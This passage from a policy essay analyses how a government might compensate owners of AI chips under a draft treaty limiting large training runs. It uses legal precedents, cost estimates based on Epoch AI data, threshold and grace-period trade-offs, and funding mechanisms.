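The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, title to all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. It required just compensation for anyone who already owned such material, or who owned a material that the commission later added to that category. A chip law could usefully cover later additions in the same way, so that if officials lowered the threshold from 16 H100s to eight, the newly covered owners would already have a right to payment.

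This nationalization cost little because the government had made nearly all the material itself. Congress began to reverse it with a 1954 act that let private companies run reactors, though the government still owned the fuel, and a 1964 law allowed private ownership of the fuel too. To deal with slow payment, the 1954 act also gave owners who thought the commission's valuation was too low 75 percent of it at once and let them sue for more.

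The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into American chemical plants, where they might learn trade secrets. The 1998 act that implements the treaty lets a company sue the United States for a taking by those inspectors, as if they were federal officials acting for a public purpose. A company that says an inspector leaked its secrets must present basic evidence, and the government then has to disprove the claim. The company must also give a year's notice before suing in the Court of Federal Claims, so the government can first seek a remedy through diplomacy.

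A chip treaty would need a similar rule on evidence, because a developer whose network design appeared in a competitor's product could rarely prove who had passed it on. The year's notice would be too long for a small firm that had lost its servers and needed money to replace them.

The program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks ran short of money. At the end of 2020, Congress set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers with up to 10 million customers for replacing equipment they had bought lawfully. In 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved about $4.98 billion in costs. It gave priority to carriers with two million customers or fewer, but promised them only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs. Larger carriers got nothing at that stage.

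Carriers had to finish the work within one year of their first payment, so accepting a partial payment set a deadline for work they couldn't afford to complete. Many asked for extensions, and equipment that Congress considered a security threat stayed in service. In December 2024, four years after the original appropriation, Congress let the FCC borrow another $3.08 billion, which covered the shortfall.

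If Congress underfunded a chip program to the same extent, the 64-chip owner would get about $553,000 for a cluster worth $1.4 million. The owner could sue for the rest if the order was a taking, but otherwise would never recover it. The government pays court judgments from a permanent fund that needs no new appropriation, so underfunding would only delay full payment to owners with valid takings claims.

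### Estimating the national bill

*How to Catch a GPU* gives a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. The figure appears to be in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, since Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s. The number of physical chips happens to be similar, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025.

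A national estimate needs several more assumptions, and some of them are guesses:

- **US share:** Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That makes about 14.5 million H100-equivalents.
- **Price:** Each H100-equivalent is worth $10,000 to $25,000, with $15,000 as the middle figure. The high figure is the bottom of the range of H100 listings, and the low one allows for chips that provide computing power more cheaply. The middle figure comes from a Google order for 400,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, worth about $15 billion according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If the order counted individual processors, each cost $37,500 and can do about 2.5 times as much as an H100.
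- **Small clusters:** *How to Catch a GPU* attributes 3.36 million of the 20.2 million to smaller or unknown owners outside China. If 72 percent of that is in the United States, it comes to 2.4 million. Perhaps 10 to 50 percent of this is in clusters of fewer than 1,000, with 25 percent, or 605,000, as the middle figure.
- **Moving:** Relocation costs an owner $6,250 per chip, including extra hosting fees, or $400,000 for 64 chips.
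- **Monitoring:** Officials watch 300 sites for three years, at $5 million to $20 million per site each year, with $10 million as the middle figure. The lowest figure would pay for 20 staff at $250,000 each.

| Scheme | Payments to owners | Monitoring for three years | Total, with middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everything | $145–364 billion | $4.5–18 billion | $150–382 billion ($227 billion) |
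| Buy clusters under 1,000 and monitor the rest | $2.4–30 billion | $4.5–18 billion | $7–48 billion ($18 billion) |
| Leave title with owners, pay small ones to move, and monitor all sites | $1.5–7.6 billion | $4.5–18 billion | $6–26 billion ($13 billion) |

Under the middle estimate, buying everything would take $218 billion in payments, about 44 times the costs the FCC approved to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The $218 billion may be too low, because Epoch AI's revenue estimates imply that Nvidia's worldwide data-center sales were about $200 billion in 2025 alone.

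The chip counts are also uncertain. Most of the sales ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and its counts don't subtract chips that owners have retired. Its chip costs exclude much of the expense of servers, networks and buildings. A government that removed the chips from a data center might face claims for the equipment left behind, which could add a lot to the first row of the table.

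More seriously, the 20.2 million figure is out of date. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it will be about 50 million by the end of 2026, and buying the American share at $15,000 each would cost about $545 billion. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, so the true cost might be somewhat lower. The cost of buying small clusters has probably grown more slowly, because large companies have been buying most of the new chips.

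Most of the money for a full purchase would go to the least sympathetic companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they own the same share of the chips in the United States, they would receive about $155 billion of the $218 billion. Some of that would go to lenders and outside investors, because companies own some data centers jointly and use others as collateral, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

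Google's chips would be especially hard to price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share of the world's AI computing power at about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs. Google spent only $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, and until recently it didn't sell them. The government would argue for compensation based on what Google paid, and Google for compensation based on the rent the chips could earn, which is probably far more.

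The purchase price overstates the final cost if the government keeps the chips running. It could recover much of its money by leasing them back to the same companies for permitted work, much as it once supplied government-owned nuclear fuel. It could also write the permitted uses into each lease instead of defending a new restriction in court. But Congress would still have to appropriate the full price up front, and the rent would depend on how much useful work the rules allowed.

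Leaving title with owners carries a different financial risk, which is that Congress might choose to compensate them for limits on use. The $13 billion figure excludes such payments because *Penn Central* probably would not require them. If an inference-only rule cut the value of every American chip by a fifth and Congress compensated owners for the loss, the cost would rise by about $44 billion.

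### What to cover and what to leave alone

A size threshold can remove many compensation claims while leaving little computing power outside the scheme, because most clusters are small but most chips are in large ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100 H100s would take 117 days to complete a training run that their draft treaty prohibits, and that 1,000 would take less than 12 days. Raising the draft's threshold from 16 H100s to 100 would exempt the 64-chip owner and many university laboratories, and each exempt cluster would still need about four months or more for one prohibited run.

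A higher threshold would also make the rule easier to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents but might miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could report a violation. A low threshold therefore costs more, because officials have to find more owners and settle more claims.

A threshold of 100 chips might not stay safe. If better algorithms triple what a given amount of computation can achieve each year, a result that takes a 117-day run now would take 39 days next year. Officials would have to lower the threshold, and each reduction would cover a new group of owners who had bought their chips under the old one. Congress could weaken these owners' claims to compensation by publishing a schedule of reductions at the start. Someone who bought 80 chips in 2028 would then know that the limit was due to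 fall to 50 in 2029.

A scheme that leaves title with the owners avoids the clearest kind of physical taking. It also spares the government from paying for the chips' income from permitted work and from taking on the risk that they become obsolete, since both stay with the owners. Owners who have to move their chips should be able to choose among private sites, so that relocation doesn't look like a seizure.

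Owners will also find it harder to claim a per se taking if they have several ways to comply. A firm might accept monitoring of its chips at their current site, move them to any licensed site, accept a permanent cap on networking, or sell them to the government. These options must be available before the deadline, unlike the one Maryland offered owners of trigger devices.

A government offer to buy can help the government defend against compensation claims even if nobody accepts it. Suppose the government promises to buy any covered cluster for 60 percent of its pre-order value. The 64-chip owner's $1.4 million cluster then can't lose more than 40 percent of its value, which is below the 50 percent loss that a court remarked on in *CCA Associates*. If the restrictions lower the market price by only a fifth, the owner can sell privately for $1.12 million, and the government spends nothing.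 If every small owner accepted the offer, it would cost the government $5.4 billion under the middle estimate. The offer wouldn't defeat a claim for a physical taking, but it would make a *Penn Central* claim much harder to win.

### Speed against cheapness

Giving owners more time costs the Treasury nothing directly, and an owner who can use a chip until it wears out needs little compensation. The table estimates the cost of buying all the American chips in the 2025 count, using the same rental assumptions as for the 64-chip owner earlier, including three years of useful work left. It also shows how many prohibited training runs a single unmonitored cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish in the meantime.

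| Grace period | Share of value the owner loses | Cost of buying everything, in today's money | Prohibited runs by one 1,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $218 billion | 0 |
| One year | 44% | $96 billion | 31 |
| Two years | 14% | $30 billion | 62 |
| Three years | 0% | $0 | 93 |

If the danger is as serious as Scher and colleagues believe, large clusters can't be given a long delay, as the last column shows. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a prohibited run in less than three hours. A grace period helps the government's legal defense, as it did against the distillers, who had seven months to sell their stock, but only if someone can still legally buy the goods.

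The government could ease the conflict by setting different dates for different duties. A ban on large training runs could take effect at once, since owners would probably lose a compensation claim over it. Orders to move or surrender chips are more likely to be takings, so they could come later. Until inspectors arrived, officials would have to rely on penalties, whistleblowers and the owners' honesty, which is a weakness. Staggering the dates is probably still better than delaying the ban until every small owner has had time to move their chips.

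The draft's timetable already puts the largest clusters first. Officials would begin monitoring sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and spend up to two years on the rest. Large sites can generally stay where they are, so acting quickly against them creates little liability, and the owners who would have to move come later in the timetable.

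But the two years are meant for finding small clusters, and owners have no right to wait that long. A better rule would let any small owner who registers in the first month keep its chips where they are for two years. The 64-chip owner would then keep about 86 percent of its cluster's remaining value, which would give it a good reason to register. Its chips could complete four prohibited runs in that time, so owners who keep their chips in place should have to accept occasional inspections.

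Congress could go further and exempt existing chips until they wear out. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the chips in the 2025 count will make up 40 percent of it after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. The exempt chips would still have the computing power of 20 million H100s. Epoch AI found that the median chip design was used for frontier training for 3.9 years after its release, but a chip remains dangerous after that because it can still complete a prohibited run, though more slowly.

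An exemption would therefore make sense only for small clusters bought before a fixed date. Those chips might become more valuable because they were unmonitored, and owners would have reason to keep repairing them. Ending the exemption when a chip was sold would prevent a trade in unmonitored chips. It would also lower the resale price, but an owner who could keep using the chips would have a weak claim to compensation for that loss.

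Rules for new chips create much less liability. Congress could require every AI chip sold after a certain date to come with registration, location reporting, a right of inspection and a government option to buy the chip at a listed price. Buyers would know these terms and could pay less for the chips, which would also reduce overinvestment. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for software on existing chips, where an owner who wanted performance or security updates would have to accept location tracking. These owners would have less choice than buyers of new chips, because a firm that handles patient scans, for example, can hardly refuse security updates.

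If other countries adopted the same rule, chips sold under the new terms would provide about 60 percent of the world's computing power within a year at current growth rates. Every month of delay adds to the stock of chips sold without such terms. Congress therefore has a good reason to set terms for new chips now, even if it isn't ready to control existing ones.

### Prices, disputes and a source of money

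A published price list would let most owners get paid without hiring an expert. As in Britain's handgun scheme, owners could choose a flat payment or an individual valuation instead of the listed price. Owners would have to be free to refuse the listed price, because courts decide what compensation is just.

Choosing the wrong formula could be expensive. Epoch AI puts the H100's release price at $34,000 in 2022 and estimates that computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. On that trend, the same computing power should cost about $11,200 four years later, so a government using it as the formula would offer the 64-chip owner roughly $718,000. That is about half of what the cluster would probably sell for during the shortage of late 2026, and many owners would sue. An index of completed sales would be a better basis for the list, with a fixed valuation date to exclude the program's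 own effect on prices.

A cutoff date for purchases, like the one in Britain's scheme, would stop dealers from importing cheap chips to sell to the government, but it would also give people who bought chips after that date a reason to hide them. Under a chip treaty, finding every cluster matters more than saving a little money, so an agency might reasonably pay a reduced price for late purchases rather than nothing.

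Arbitration could settle many disputes in months. If an agency offered $1.2 million and the 64-chip owner wanted $1.6 million, the agency could pay the $1.2 million at once and let an arbitrator choose one of the two figures. This would give each side a reason to name a sensible figure. The award should bind only owners who agreed to arbitrate, and others could still go to the Court of Federal Claims. A cloud company with billions of dollars at stake would probably go to court.

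All of this needs money that doesn't depend on next year's budget. The Defense Production Act's fund is capped at $750 million, about 8 percent of the $9 billion needed to buy small clusters under the middle assumptions. A standing appropriation with no ceiling would avoid partial payments like the FCC's, but Congress is rarely willing to give an agency an open-ended budget. It could instead set a fixed amount and require no owner to move or surrender chips until the agency has reserved the money to pay for them. The program might then move more slowly than planned, but small firms wouldn't have to cover the shortfall.

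A fixed budget could also affect owners' right to compensation. If the statute forbids purchases beyond the appropriation, officials who keep collecting chips after the money runs out may be breaking an express limit. Under *Darby*, owners could then lose their right to compensation, though they could ask a court to stop the program. Tying each order to reserved funds would prevent that loss too.

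### The draft treaty's storage and compensation programs

Appendix D of the draft by Scher and colleagues includes "storage and compensation programs" among the ways to bring chips under monitoring. Governments could buy chips and place them in monitored facilities, or owners could house their chips there while keeping control of them. Subsidized electricity could encourage owners to take part. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction to prevent their repair and use elsewhere.

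Scher and colleagues think these programs could account for a large share of the domestic effort. They rate the programs as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 chips and somewhat useful at about 1,000, and don't list them as useful for larger sites. This fits the legal risks well, because small owners are the hardest to find and the most likely to have to move, and an owner who sells willingly has no taking to sue over.

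The draft treaty says only that governments "may" offer compensation. It doesn't specify a price, valuation date, payment deadline or source of money. It also provides nothing for an owner who declines to take part and then has to move their chips anyway. A country could adopt the treaty, offer owners nothing and leave its courts to decide who is entitled to payment.

Cheap electricity would also be of limited help. An H100 uses 700 watts, and a data center typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 64 H100s would use about $63,000 of electricity a year. Even three years of free power would cover less than half of the $400,000 that moving costs the firm in the estimate above.

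The programs also give owners little reason to act early, and some would wait for a better offer. A lower price for latecomers wouldn't solve this, because the government would still owe market value for any chips it eventually took. A bonus for early sellers would work better. Paying 10 percent above market value for all small clusters would add about $900 million to the middle estimate, which seems a reasonable price for bringing them under control months sooner.

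The draft could also lead to a much larger bill that its compensation programs don't address. Its governing council could require a country that broke the treaty to give up AI hardware. A country that withdrew would have to move all of its covered clusters to approved control abroad or permanently disable them during a 12-month notice period. If the United States withdrew, its government would be taking or disabling the chips of companies that had followed the rules. Compensating them would cost about as much as buying all the chips, so Congress should decide who would bear that loss before the country joins.
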